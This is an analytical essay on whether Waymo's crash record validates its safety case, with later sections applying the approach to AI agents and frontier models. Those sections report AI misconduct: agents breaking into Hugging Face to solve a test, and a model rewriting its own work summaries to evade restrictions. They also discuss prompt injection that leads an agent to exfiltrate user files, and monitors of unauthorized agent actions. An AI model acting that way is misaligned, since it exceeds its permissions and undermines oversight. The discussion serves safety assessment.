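In 24 of the 48 rear-end crashes, the Waymo was waiting at a stop sign or traffic light and probably could have done little to avoid being hit. Understanding AI concludes that other drivers caused the great majority of the crashes, and that when Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were almost always too cautious.

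The table sorts the crashes mainly by who hit whom, not by who contributed to them. The US 101 crash is in the row for crashes in which nobody hit the Waymo, although the article treats the stop as one of Waymo's worst mistakes. Some of the rear-end crashes may also have begun with needless braking. In one, Waymo wrote that its car had stopped after the "detection of a potential nearby emergency vehicle", which may not have existed. In another, the car started to move, then stopped and turned on its hazard lights, and Waymo did not say why.

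Readers can't settle such cases from Waymo's account alone, because Waymo chooses which details to include. Jang's comparison of narratives with recorded points of contact showed that such accounts can be misleading. The review also has no matching sample of human crashes, so it cannot show whether 48 rear-end crashes is high for that many miles.

A larger limitation is that the review covers only crashes. Almost all of the documented school-bus violations happened during the seven months it covers, but none could be included in its sample. Including them would have changed the picture of Waymo's faults, because driving past a stop arm to get out of a bus's way is not an error of excessive caution.

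One of the four unclear cases shows how the assessment of a crash can depend on when the analysis starts. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a child who ran into the road near an elementary school in Santa Monica, and she had minor injuries. Waymo said its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact and that, according to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough to begin with, since it was near a school at drop-off time.

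The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone began 40 feet away. Over a given distance, steady braking reduces the square of a car's speed by a fixed amount. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph or less, a reduction of at least 17² − 6² = 253, while stopping from 15 mph requires a reduction of 15² = 225. If the car had been going 15 mph and braked equally hard over the same distance, it would have stopped before reaching her. Waymo's comparison may be correct without answering NHTSA's question.

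### The case against relying on net risk

Waymo's refusal to stop driving at school-bus hours is easier to defend if only the total amount of harm matters. Suppose its cars drove 100,000 miles a week in Austin during those hours. Human drivers there have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, compared with about 0.5 for Waymo. If every rider had switched to a car with a human driver, the halt would have caused about one extra injury crash every four weeks. The district was recording about three violations every two weeks. If one in 1,000 violations injured a child, this would happen less than once every 12 years. That injury would probably be worse than those in a typical crash, but on these invented numbers, Waymo would still do less harm by continuing to drive.

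Koopman and Widen reject this way of deciding. They want a computer driver to owe other people the same duty of care as a human driver, and the law judges human drivers by what they did on a particular occasion. A driver who passes a school bus's stop arm cannot use 20 years without a crash as a defense. A low average also matters less if the remaining risk shifts to vulnerable people. Everyone on Austin's roads benefits when Waymo avoids intersection crashes, but the danger from this fault fell on children who took the bus.

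Their argument is strongest when the developer knows about a fault and can limit it with little loss. The calculation above compares only two options, driving as usual and not driving at all. Waymo might also have made its cars wait at every stopped school bus until a person had checked that the stop arm was retracted, or routed them away from school bus stops during the hours when the buses run. Either measure could have kept most of the benefit while exposing fewer children to the fault.

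A ban on every careless act would be too strict, though. No driver obeys every rule on every trip, so a ban would keep even a very safe fleet off the road, and people who rode with human drivers instead would face more danger. The principle works better as a limit on what a developer may do after it learns of a fault. The developer then has to reduce the danger to the people most exposed, whatever the fleet's average risk, unless doing so would put others at greater risk.

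### Waymo's reply, tested on the school buses

Favarò and colleagues call the choice between overall crash rates and acceptable behaviour in single events a "false choice". They say a developer needs both, and that it is a mistake to present the debate as being between people who count total harm and people who care about principles. The approval criterion for rules of the road reflects this view, because reviewers examine selected individual events as well as scores and violation rates.

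Waymo's response to the school-bus fault partly supports this reply. The company rushed out a fix and recalled 3,067 vehicles over a fault that had caused no collisions, which it would have had no reason to do if it cared only about crash rates. A Waymo manager, Vishay Nihalani, told Good Morning America that "just operating safely isn't enough" and that the cars also need to follow the rules.

But the August release had passed Waymo's review, so the criterion did not catch the fault before deployment. Waymo has not explained why. One possible reason is that the cars usually stopped for the bus at first. The mistake came several seconds later, so a test that ended when the car stopped would have recorded a pass. The fault also involved a conflict between two of Waymo's aims, because the car broke a traffic rule to avoid impeding another vehicle. Tests of each aim on its own could easily miss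 that conflict.

According to Waymo's recall report, the company's Safety Board reviewed how often people illegally pass school buses before it chose a recall. That information helps in judging how serious the fault was, but it is a poor reason to tolerate it. In the January 12 incident, five human drivers passed the same bus, so the Waymo did no worse than the traffic around it, but all six vehicles would have endangered a child stepping into the road.

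The rules-of-the-road criterion is also more like a crash rate than Waymo's reply suggests, because a target such as a "success rate per encounter" is still an average. If Waymo's cars met 3,000 stopped school buses a week and handled 99.9% of them correctly, they would still pass about three illegally. Such a target could be demanding and much better than human driving, but Koopman and Widen's objection would still apply. To answer it, Waymo would need to say which violations it will not accept, however rare, once it knows their cause, and what it will stop doing until it has fixed them.

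## Whether field data confirms the predictions, and who can check

Waymo concludes from its crash record that its cars crash less often than human drivers and that its approval process predicts well. Outsiders can check the first conclusion against public figures. In August 2025, Waymo called the data on its safety page "retrospective validation of our performance on the road", which covers only the first conclusion. The crash rate would be just as low if Waymo had predicted one twice as high, so validating the prediction requires comparing it with the actual rate.

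### What field data can do for each claim

A safety case contains many claims besides those about the crash rate. The table separates crash records from other data from a fleet in service, such as near misses, video and remote workers' answers.

| Claim | Crash records | Other records from service |
|---|---|---|
| The cars crash less often than human drivers | Can confirm it for injuries, in the cities and releases they cover; too few miles for deaths | Add little |
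| The simulator predicts accurately | Can confirm it for common minor crashes, if Waymo fixed the prediction first; can only refute it for rare severe ones | Can confirm it sooner, by comparing real and simulated near misses |
| The car avoids collisions as well as an attentive driver | Can refute it; a low count may only mean few conflicts | Can confirm it for common conflicts, if Waymo counts the conflicts too |
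| The list of hazards is complete | Can only refute it | Can only refute it, usually sooner |
| The car obeys traffic rules | Almost no bearing on it | Can confirm a success rate per encounter, or refute a claim that the car never breaks a rule |
| Remote workers help the car correctly | Almost no bearing on it | Can confirm an error rate, if somebody checks a sample of answers |

Field data can give the hazard list only indirect support, because a rare hazard could still be missing after any number of miles without a new kind of event. A single such event proves that the list was incomplete. Waymo can show, at most, that it finds new hazards less and less often.

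If a Waymo hits a cyclist whom NIEON, the model of an attentive driver, would have avoided, the crash counts against the car. But Waymo applies its collision avoidance criterion to a whole group of conflicts, so the cars can still meet it after several such crashes. To check whether they do, an outsider would need to know how many similar conflicts the cars handled well, and Waymo does not publish that number.

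### The credibility paradox

*Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023), a short conference paper from Waymo, discusses how outcomes on the road relate to the decision to deploy. It describes a "credibility paradox" in comparisons with human drivers. A Waymo's sensors detect even very light contact, so the company has plenty of data on minor events, but human drivers seldom report theirs. Most countries record human drivers' serious crashes accurately, but a driverless fleet has too few of them for a confident estimate.

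To reduce the problem, Waymo supplements police records with dashcam footage and studies that continuously record ordinary drivers. It also looks for minor events that could easily have been worse, a practice safety engineers call "mining the diamond". For example, a Waymo that brushes a cyclist's rear wheel at walking pace deserves more attention than one nudged by another car at a red light, even if neither event injures anyone.

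Checking Waymo's predictions against its own crash records requires no data on human drivers, so it doesn't matter how many crashes people fail to report. Minor contacts, which are nearly useless for comparing Waymo with human drivers, are the best data for testing its simulator because the fleet has many of them and records almost all. However, a simulator that predicts 3 mph contacts correctly can still be wrong about crashes at 40 mph.

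Favaro and colleagues also write that a company's predictions are based on simulation and supervised driving before its first deployment, and later rely more on the driverless record of earlier releases. Using that record should make predictions more accurate, but it also makes a correct prediction weaker evidence that the simulator is accurate. If the last release had 0.7 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo correctly predicts 0.7 for the next, the result may show only that the two releases are alike.

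### A test of prediction

In a fair test, Waymo would record a predicted crash rate for one release before launch, with an interval around it, and specify which kinds of crashes count and on which roads. It would then count those kinds of crashes for the same release on the same roads.

Suppose Waymo is about to run a new release in Phoenix and Los Angeles. It predicts 0.6 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 1.0 in Los Angeles, and thinks the true rates could be about a third higher or lower. It plans 15 million miles in Phoenix and 5 million in Los Angeles, so it expects 9 crashes in Phoenix and 5 in Los Angeles, or 14 in total. Allowing for chance and uncertainty in the rates, the 95% interval for the total is roughly 6 to 23. The prediction would pass if the release had 12 crashes, but 27 would mean something was wrong with the simulation, the benchmark data or the assumptions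 about the two cities.

A release can pass fairly easily even if it is worse than predicted. If its true crash rate is 43% higher than predicted, it would have 20 crashes on average and still stay within the interval almost four times in five. Waymo could learn more by counting contacts of any severity. If it predicts 8 per million miles, give or take 12%, it expects 160 contacts, with an interval of about 129 to 191. A release whose true contact rate is 43% higher than predicted would have less than a 1% chance of falling within that interval.

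Waymo has to set its predicted crash rates separately for each city, because its fleet may not drive the planned number of miles in each one. If it drove 5 million miles in Phoenix and 15 million in Los Angeles, the same predicted rates would give 18 crashes instead of 14. An outsider who knew only the original total might blame the simulator for a difference caused by dispatching.

The definition of a crash matters just as much. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other party's was. Operators tow their own cars when the software can't resume driving, even after slight damage. Damage does not explain the difference, because the automated vehicle is usually standing still when the other party hits it. A company that predicted "crashes with a tow" from human data would therefore be checking its prediction against a count that depends partly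 on how it recovers its cars.

Waymo should also compare its predictions with the simplest alternative, which is to assume that each release will crash as often as the last. Over ten releases, it could add up the errors of both methods. If its own total were no smaller, the simulations would be adding little to the crash forecast, though they might still be good at finding faults.

Waymo may already check its predictions against field data. Favarò and colleagues (2025) write that monitoring after a launch provides information to "confirm pre-deployment estimates", a phrase that assumes a favourable result. Outsiders cannot make the comparison, because Waymo publishes neither its targets nor its prediction for any release, and the public crash files barely distinguish one release from another.

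Waymo could let others check its forecasts without revealing its methods to competitors. It could give each forecast to a regulator in a sealed file, or publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, which would hide the forecast but expose any later change to it. It could release the forecast once the cars had driven the planned miles.

### Which crashes disappeared

Without the forecasts, an outsider can only check whether the kinds of crashes that Waymo's system avoided in simulation have also become rare on the road. The table uses Waymo's figures for roughly its first 220 million driverless miles. "Expected" is the number of crashes that human drivers would have had.

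| Crash type | What earlier tests suggested | Injury crashes (expected / Waymo) | Airbag crashes (expected / Waymo) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at intersections | A large reduction: the system avoided most reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, including ones with turning cars | 340 / 13 | 206 / 11 |
| Single vehicle | Very few: none in the Phoenix data from 2019 and 2020 | 60 / 2 | 45 / 0 |
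| Rear-end | A smaller reduction: the car cannot control the driver behind | 139 / 73 | 48 / 28 |
| Following an earlier crash | Nothing: the simulations ignored second impacts | 46 / 19 | 25 / 17 |

This order is what one would expect from the simulations, and it held as more miles came in. Subtracting an earlier edition of the same figures leaves about 50 million newer miles, in which Waymo had 3 injury crashes at intersections, compared with 78 expected for human drivers, and 16 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 37. The reduction was smaller for crashes that follow an earlier one, with 8 compared with 11. These numbers are small, but the published simulations made no prediction for this type of crash.

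Waymo had 8 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, and human drivers would have had 11. The difference is too small to mean much, which is unsurprising because in the Phoenix simulations, a wrong-way car hit a Waymo that had already braked to a stop.

The 47 contacts that Schwall and colleagues analyzed in 2020 included no collisions with fixed objects, but Waymo's cars later hit gates and chains often enough to prompt a recall in 2025. Few of these crashes injured anyone, so the injury figures for single-vehicle crashes still look excellent.

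This agreement should probably not count for much in the simulator's favour, because predictions that almost everyone would have made do little to distinguish a good simulator from a poor one. Someone with no simulator could have guessed that a car that is never drunk and obeys red lights would have fewer crashes at intersections, and that people would keep driving into the back of it. Jang cites an analysis of California's reports from September 2014 to March 2017, which had already found that most crashes of test vehicles were rear-end collisions with the automated car in front.

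The position of the car at impact allows a somewhat sharper check. In the Chandler reconstructions, Waymo's system did better than the attentive driver mainly because it reacted sooner. If it does so on the road, it should often have stopped by the time a crash happens. Jang compared crashes of driverless vehicles, about four-fifths of them Waymos, with human crashes of the same type:

| Crash type | Automated vehicle stationary at impact | Human-driven vehicle stationary at impact |
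|---|---|---|
| Straight crossing paths | 20% | 0.4% |
| One vehicle turns into the other's path | 42% | 5% |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 65% | 6% |
| Rear-end | 52% | 65% |

The first three rows are consistent with early braking, but they would also be consistent with a car that stops in the middle of a junction for no good reason, and the table doesn't show which is happening. Waymo's collision avoidance score also leaves out impacts while the car is stationary, so it would not count many of the kinds of crashes that still happen in service.

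### Whether the severity matched

The published Phoenix results from 2020 come closest to a numerical forecast. They implied 7.6 contacts per million miles without a specialist at the wheel, including 1.3 severe enough to set off an airbag. Favaro and colleagues present that data set alongside Waymo's first million driverless miles. They don't compare the rates, but readers can do so using the numbers in the paper.

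In that first million miles, Waymo had 20 contacts, more than two and a half times the 7.6 expected at the Phoenix rate. If 7.6 were the true average, the probability of 20 or more contacts would be below one in a thousand. But nobody reported an injury in any of the 20, and only two resembled the crashes in a federal sample of collisions serious enough to need a tow truck. Those two are compatible with the prediction of 1.3 airbag crashes, although needing a tow and setting off an airbag are different measures of severity.

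Over the longer record, the error is in the opposite direction. Waymo had about 66 airbag crashes in roughly 220 million miles, or 0.3 per million. That is less than a quarter of the Phoenix figure and below its entire interval of 0.6 to 2.6.

The 2020 figures were too low for minor contacts and too high for airbag crashes. Schwall and colleagues were describing one system in one area and did not claim to forecast later releases in other cities, so it would be unfair to call this a failed prediction. Either better software or a simulator that overstated crash severity could explain the fall in airbag crashes. The public record cannot separate these explanations, so a proper test has to hold the software release and the roads constant.

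In the Chandler reconstructions, Waymo's system cut the estimated risk of serious injury by 93% when it was the responder. Waymo reports a similar figure in service, with 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the reconstructions began with fatal crashes, while the service figure covers ordinary driving in five areas and crashes that either party started. The service figure is also based on only 3 serious-injury crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. NIEON, the model of an attentive driver, achieved 84% in Chandler. The field data can therefore barely distinguish the system Waymo simulated from a merely attentive driver, even ignoring the differences between the two sets of crashes.

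### What outside auditors have checked

Someone with access to Waymo's files could do much better. The company has given TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification firm, access for three reviews. Waymo (2024) announced the first, which covered its work with police and fire crews. The other two covered the safety case programme and remote assistance and took several months. Waymo (2025) announced their results in November 2025.

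For the safety case programme, the auditors read Waymo's policies on how staff write claims, choose evidence and manage the process, and interviewed employees to see whether practice matched the policies. They compared the programme with ISO 15026-2, an international standard for the structure and contents of safety cases, and with a guide from the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, on how to assess them. Waymo says the programme met the standard and followed all of the guide.

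For remote assistance, TÜV SÜD spent several days on site and examined how workers are trained and do the job. It found that Waymo's policies and practices followed another AVSC guide. The remote worker's mistake with the school bus in Austin came two months after the announcement. Even a well-run programme will have some mistakes, so this one does not show that the audit was wrong, but a finding about training and procedure does not establish how often workers make mistakes.

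The audits make it less likely that nobody uses Waymo's safety case, which was one of the general worries about safety cases. But Waymo describes an audit of process, and its announcement does not indicate that the auditors compared predicted with actual crashes or judged whether the targets were strict enough. The guides also come from the industry, and in 2024 the head of Waymo's best-practice team, Francesca Favarò, said that the company had "spent years informing industry best practices".

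### What Aurora shows

Aurora, which operates driverless trucks in Texas, instead publishes the outline of its safety case online as a tree of claims. The top claim is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. It branches into five claims, that the vehicles are proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. A reader can follow each branch down to narrower claims and look for gaps.

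Waymo has not published its safety case as a tree of claims, as Aurora has, but its downloadable mileage and crash data give outsiders far more to work with than such a tree does. Aurora's outline shows what the company believes it must prove but omits the evidence and numerical results, so outsiders can't test Aurora's predictions either.

### What the law requires

Regulators can demand information that companies prefer to keep private, and new international rules give them more reason to. In June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global regulations for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The regulations require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, show that their vehicles pose no unreasonable risk, and monitor and report on performance after deployment.

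The safety case is central to these rules, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which the law firm Sidley published while the rules were still a draft. Authorities can examine whether a simulator is credible and ask for demonstrations or more tests. The draft set no numerical pass marks. It required, for example, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision", but gave no maximum acceptable failure rate.

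After deployment, manufacturers must report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This wording seems broader than the American crash-reporting order and might include a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone. An authority with both the safety case and these reports could compare predictions with outcomes if the safety case contained predictions. The published accounts of the rules mention no requirement to include them for each release.

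The forum adopted the same text under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals, while the 1998 agreement, which the United States, Canada and China use, has no such arrangement. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month, but a UN official gave the date as January 2027 in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. The two dates may refer to different agreements.

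The European Union already had its own rules in Regulation 2022/1426, which requires an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and reports from vehicles in service. It also gives an indicative criterion of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, and a fleet would have to drive 750 million miles without a death to confirm from field data alone that it meets that rate.

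Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 holds automated vehicles to the standard of a careful and competent human driver and makes it an offence to give regulators false safety information. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027.

None of this gives American regulators a right to see Waymo's forecasts. Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which a safety case is not. NHTSA asked for comments on the UN draft in January 2026, but Sidley thought the United States would almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill Representative Bob Latta introduced in February, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles. The agency spent the first half of the year on "regulatory relief" for manufacturers, according to Covington's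 *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026).

In 2021, Waymo proposed a federal rule under which manufacturers would at first certify their own safety cases, according to a 2023 paper by Favarò and colleagues. Such a rule would require every developer to write a safety case, but outsiders would gain little unless someone outside the company could read it.

California has more direct control, because its Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits and can restrict them, as it did on freeways. Its 2025 draft rules made a safety case part of the permit application. Since July 2026, state law has also let police send the company a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, and the company must forward it to the department. These notices give the state evidence of rule-breaking that doesn't depend on a crash or on Waymo's own monitoring.

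The nearest federal substitute is a defect investigation, in which NHTSA could ask Waymo what crash rate it had predicted for a release, just as the agency asked how often the cars had encountered stopped school buses.

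## What other AI systems can take from this practice

Waymo's crash record is informative partly because driving is unusually easy to measure. Developers of other AI systems would need most of the conditions in the table to learn as much from their own records. The table compares driverless taxis with software that reads breast X-rays for signs of cancer and a language-model agent that carries out tasks on a computer by browsing websites, running programs and sending messages.

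| Condition | Driverless taxis | Cancer-screening software | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable exposure | Miles | Scans | Tasks, which vary enormously in length and danger |
| Human benchmark | Police-reported crashes | Radiologists who read the same scans | Few records of comparable human work |
| Bounded domain | Approved roads and conditions | Approved scanners, patients and purpose | Almost anything a user can describe |
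| Minor harms before severe ones | Yes, for most kinds of crash | Partly, but slow to appear | For some failures only |
| Compulsory incident reports | Yes | Yes, if somebody links the harm to the software | No common standard for disclosing unintended behaviour |
| Ability to withdraw | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless the developer has released the model for download |

### Software that reads scans

Software that reads medical scans has a better human benchmark than Waymo does. A developer can give the same scans to the software and to a group of radiologists, but nobody can put a human driver and a Waymo through the same conflict except in simulation. The software's approved limits, such as the type of scanner and the age of the patients, work much like an operational design domain. Moving the software to a hospital with different scanners is like opening a taxi service in a new city.

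However, a tumour that screening software misses may not come to light for a year or more, whereas a crash is obvious at once. In a hypothetical screening programme, 500 of 100,000 women have cancer and the software misses 50 of them. An update then raises the misses to 75. If half of the missed cancers come to light within a year, the hospital would know of 25 misses with the old version and about 38 with the new one. By then, the developer may have replaced the software again.

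False alarms come to light much sooner than missed cancers, because follow-up tests can often rule out cancer within weeks. But they are a misleading early indicator. Software that flags fewer scans will raise fewer false alarms and may also miss more tumours, so the early figures could improve while patients were worse off. Radiologists could reread a random sample of the scans that the software cleared, but 10,000 of those scans would contain only about five missed cancers before the update and eight after it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

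Medical device manufacturers have to report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, but someone first has to suspect the product. A doctor who finds an advanced tumour may never learn that software cleared the patient's scan two years earlier.

Withdrawing faulty software works better when it reads scans than when it drives cars, because Waymo cannot undo a crash. The hospital can go back to using radiologists, then run corrected software on its stored scans to find the patients whose cancer the earlier version missed. Some of those patients will still benefit from treatment.

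### A million agent tasks without an incident

An agent's tasks are easy to count but hard to compare, since summarizing an email and rewriting a company's payroll database each count as one task. If an agent completes a million tasks without a serious incident, the rule of three puts its incident rate below 3 per million with 95% confidence, provided that future tasks resemble past ones. At 10 million tasks a day, a rate below that limit could still mean nearly 30 serious incidents a day.

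The limit also depends on whether exposure is measured in tasks or hours. If the tasks took five minutes on average, the record covers about 83,000 hours. An eight-hour task is 96 times as long, so if risk grows in proportion to time, its limit is about 1 in 3,500 instead of 1 in 333,000.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that works on a problem for long periods, which gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that earlier tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access to it. OpenAI concluded that tests are most useful when they match the mix and length of real tasks.

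A clean record provides even less evidence about a harm that can occur only under a particular condition. For example, an agent can follow hidden instructions on a web page to send its user's files to a stranger only if it encounters such a page. The table shows what a million incident-free tasks would reveal about the agent's behaviour on those pages.

| How often the agent meets such a page | Expected encounters in a million tasks | Highest plausible failure rate per encounter |
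|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 tasks | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Once in 100,000 tasks | 10 | 30% |
| Once in 10 million tasks | 0.1 | 100% |

In the last row, there is a 90% chance that the agent never met such a page during the million clean tasks, so it might obey the hidden instructions every time it does meet one. A service that ran a billion tasks a month would then expose about 100 users' files each month. That is 0.1 per million tasks, well within the limit of 3, so the limit calculated from the clean tasks was correct even though those tasks did not reveal the problem.

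Attackers can also change how often the condition arises. People will plant more of these pages once they learn that the trick works, whereas snow does not become more common in Denver because a car handles it badly. If the agent began to encounter such a page in one of every 10,000 tasks, a billion tasks would expose 100,000 users' files.

An outsider cannot calculate these limits without knowing how many tasks the agent has completed and how many went wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI published reports of six incidents of "misalignment", its term for behaviour that people did not intend. In one, an unreleased model had rewritten summaries of its own work to disregard its normal restrictions, and OpenAI found 27 instances of this. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's warning that the reports do not reflect how often misalignment occurs. According to The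 Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI also said that the industry has no common framework with explicit standards for disclosing misalignment.

### Safety cases without a crash record

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable models, worry about harms that are too rare and severe to measure this way. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case for frontier AI as a rationale that the chance of catastrophe during one deployment period is below some threshold, and gives 0.1% as an example. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 3,000 such periods without a catastrophe to confirm this from the record alone.

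*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches an even stricter target of less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Confirming that would take 30 million years of operation. Both numbers in the target are illustrative, and Buhl and colleagues do not claim that their sketch would be sufficient. But any threshold low enough to be acceptable for mass deaths would take too long to confirm this way, so the safety argument has to rest on smaller claims that people can test.

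Clymer and colleagues sort the possible arguments into four types. Records from service can do something different for each.

- Inability: the system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions. To support this, a team of testers lists ways to cause harm, designs safe substitute tasks, and trains the model on them to bring out any hidden ability. One real success by a user would refute the claim, but a lack of successes may only mean that few skilled people tried.
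- Control: the system is capable of harm, but monitoring or isolation prevents it. The attempts that these measures block are a kind of near miss, so they can provide useful data before anyone gets hurt.
- Trustworthiness: the system could cause harm but reliably behaves as intended. This is closest to what Waymo claims about its driving, and ordinary use can support it for situations that arise often.
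- Deference: a credible AI adviser judges the system to be safe. Developers can compare the adviser's past judgements with what happened, though they would have few severe cases to check. The adviser may also share the system's mistakes, as Waymo's Critic may share those of its driving software.

The UK AI Security Institute has added a research agenda, sketches and templates, including one for arguing that a model is unable to carry out cyberattacks. That argument may soon stop working for the most capable models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence in August that the company's next model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A developer with such a model has to argue instead that its controls hold or that the model behaves well.

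Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, partly because such evidence is hard to produce when accidents are rare. Practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but they also write them, so their opinion is only modest support for extending the method to a field with far less data.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

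Waymo's safety case covers a service that carries passengers, but a capable agent can cause harm before its developer releases it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to solve a test question. Testing such a system exposes others to risk, so the developer needs a safety argument before the tests begin.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power is hard because new capabilities bring unexpected complexity.

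The documentation would cover how training shapes the model's behaviour, how the developer contains the model, and how it monitors what the model does. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, the process then has several checks:

- Another member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond.
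- Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
- If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.
- If a new finding could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, the developer starts a prepared plan to pause all the affected runs.

The dissenting report gives objections a firmer place than the counter-argument column in Waymo's template does, and the veto is stricter than Waymo's practice of weighing all the results together. But the dissenter and the leaders work for OpenAI, which has its own reasons to want the run to go ahead. Clymer and colleagues recommend a more independent check, in which outside experts write a "risk case" that regulators read alongside the safety case, as in a trial. They credit the idea to Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry into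 the Nimrod crash.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described safety cases as a process the company had introduced, and set out a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, doubted whether the September proposals would be enough but thought that fully implementing them would put the industry "miles ahead" of where it was.

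### Safety cases that change during service

A safety case describes a system at one moment, and an AI agent can change more between reviews than a car does. Waymo approves a release that stays the same until the next one. An agent's users can give it new tools, better instructions or software that lets many copies work together, so it may become more capable without an update from its developer.

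Buhl and colleagues deal with this by including a buffer in their sketch. The developer shows that the model would still be safe after a year of expected improvements in tools and prompting, and after a certain amount of extra training. Once progress uses up the buffer, the developer has to write a new case. This works only if somebody keeps measuring progress, because a sudden advance could use up the buffer before the year is over.

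Clymer and colleagues go further, recommending that outside auditors monitor whether the safety case still holds and revoke the system's certificate as soon as evidence invalidates the case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) compares frontier safety cases with practice in safety-critical industries, where a safety case is supposed to remain in use throughout a system's life.

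Software could do some of this checking. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes proposals for a dynamic safety case, which a computer can evaluate while the system operates. Each claim would need a measurement and a limit. For instance, a developer might claim that its monitor catches at least 95% of an agent's unauthorized actions. Staff could stage 200 violations every week and count how many the monitor catches. If the number fell from 192 to 170, the claim would fail, and so would every broader claim that depends on it.

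A dynamic case can reveal a weak monitor within days, long before a serious incident, and let the developer respond. But it tests only the written claims. If an agent found a way to cause harm that looked nothing like the staged violations, every measurement could stay within its limit. A bad result also needs to trigger a response, such as a restriction that managers agreed on beforehand. Otherwise, the developer may document a problem in detail without anyone acting on it.

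### What researchers have borrowed from driving

*Expanding the classical V-model for the development of complex systems incorporating AI* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) is the most direct attempt to generalize Waymo's practice. The V-model is a traditional engineering process in which engineers break a system's requirements down into requirements for its parts, then test from the parts back up to the whole. Ullrich and colleagues turn this process into a repeating cycle that uses data from each round of service to improve the next. They borrow Waymo's distinction between predictions before deployment and measurements afterwards.

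Ullrich and colleagues take the "data engine" from Tesla, in which new software runs silently in customers' cars without controlling them. More than 200 triggers flag possible mistakes, and engineers use the flagged examples to retrain the software. Ullrich and colleagues say OpenAI uses a similar cycle of collecting data and retraining.

Silent running works very well for the cancer software. The hospital can record the new version's output for each scan, while doctors ignore it, and later compare it with the patient's diagnosis. Silent running works less well for an agent, whose next action depends on how a website or colleague responds to its last one. A silent agent can propose one step, but, as in a replayed drive, whatever happens next is a response to what somebody else did.

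Ullrich and colleagues leave each developer to supply the safety argument. This makes their process general, but it omits the part that is hardest to transfer from cars to other systems. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) addresses that part, citing Koopman's guide to UL 4600 alongside templates for frontier models. AI also affects safety assurance for driving. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of that field, concludes that assurance there needs to rely more on data because of AI's characteristics.

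In 2018, a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, with a human supervisor behind the wheel. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) points out that federal investigators blamed inadequate safety measures and people's failure to engage with them more than the technical fault. An AI agent that asks its user to approve every action could fail in the same way if the user clicks "yes" without reading.

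### What carries over

A developer can set targets in advance without a human benchmark or a bounded domain. For example, before giving an agent to employees, it could predict that the agent will take 20 unauthorized actions per 100,000 tasks. If the prediction is right, the count over 100,000 tasks should fall between about 12 and 29, allowing for chance. A count of 65 would show that the tests missed something, and the developer could find out why before releasing the agent to the public.

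The comparison would fail if the monitor changed in the meantime. A new monitor that caught twice as many of the same actions would make the agent look twice as bad, just as a city's recorded crash rate would rise if people began reporting more of their crashes. Developers could avoid this by running both monitors together for a while.

Capping exposure can also limit harm from other AI systems when the harm accumulates with use. If an agent wrongly deletes a user's files once in 50,000 tasks, a first stage capped at 100,000 tasks would cause about two losses, compared with 20,000 in a billion tasks. A cap does much less against a person who needs only one successful attempt to do great harm, so the developer has to address that risk by limiting who gets access.

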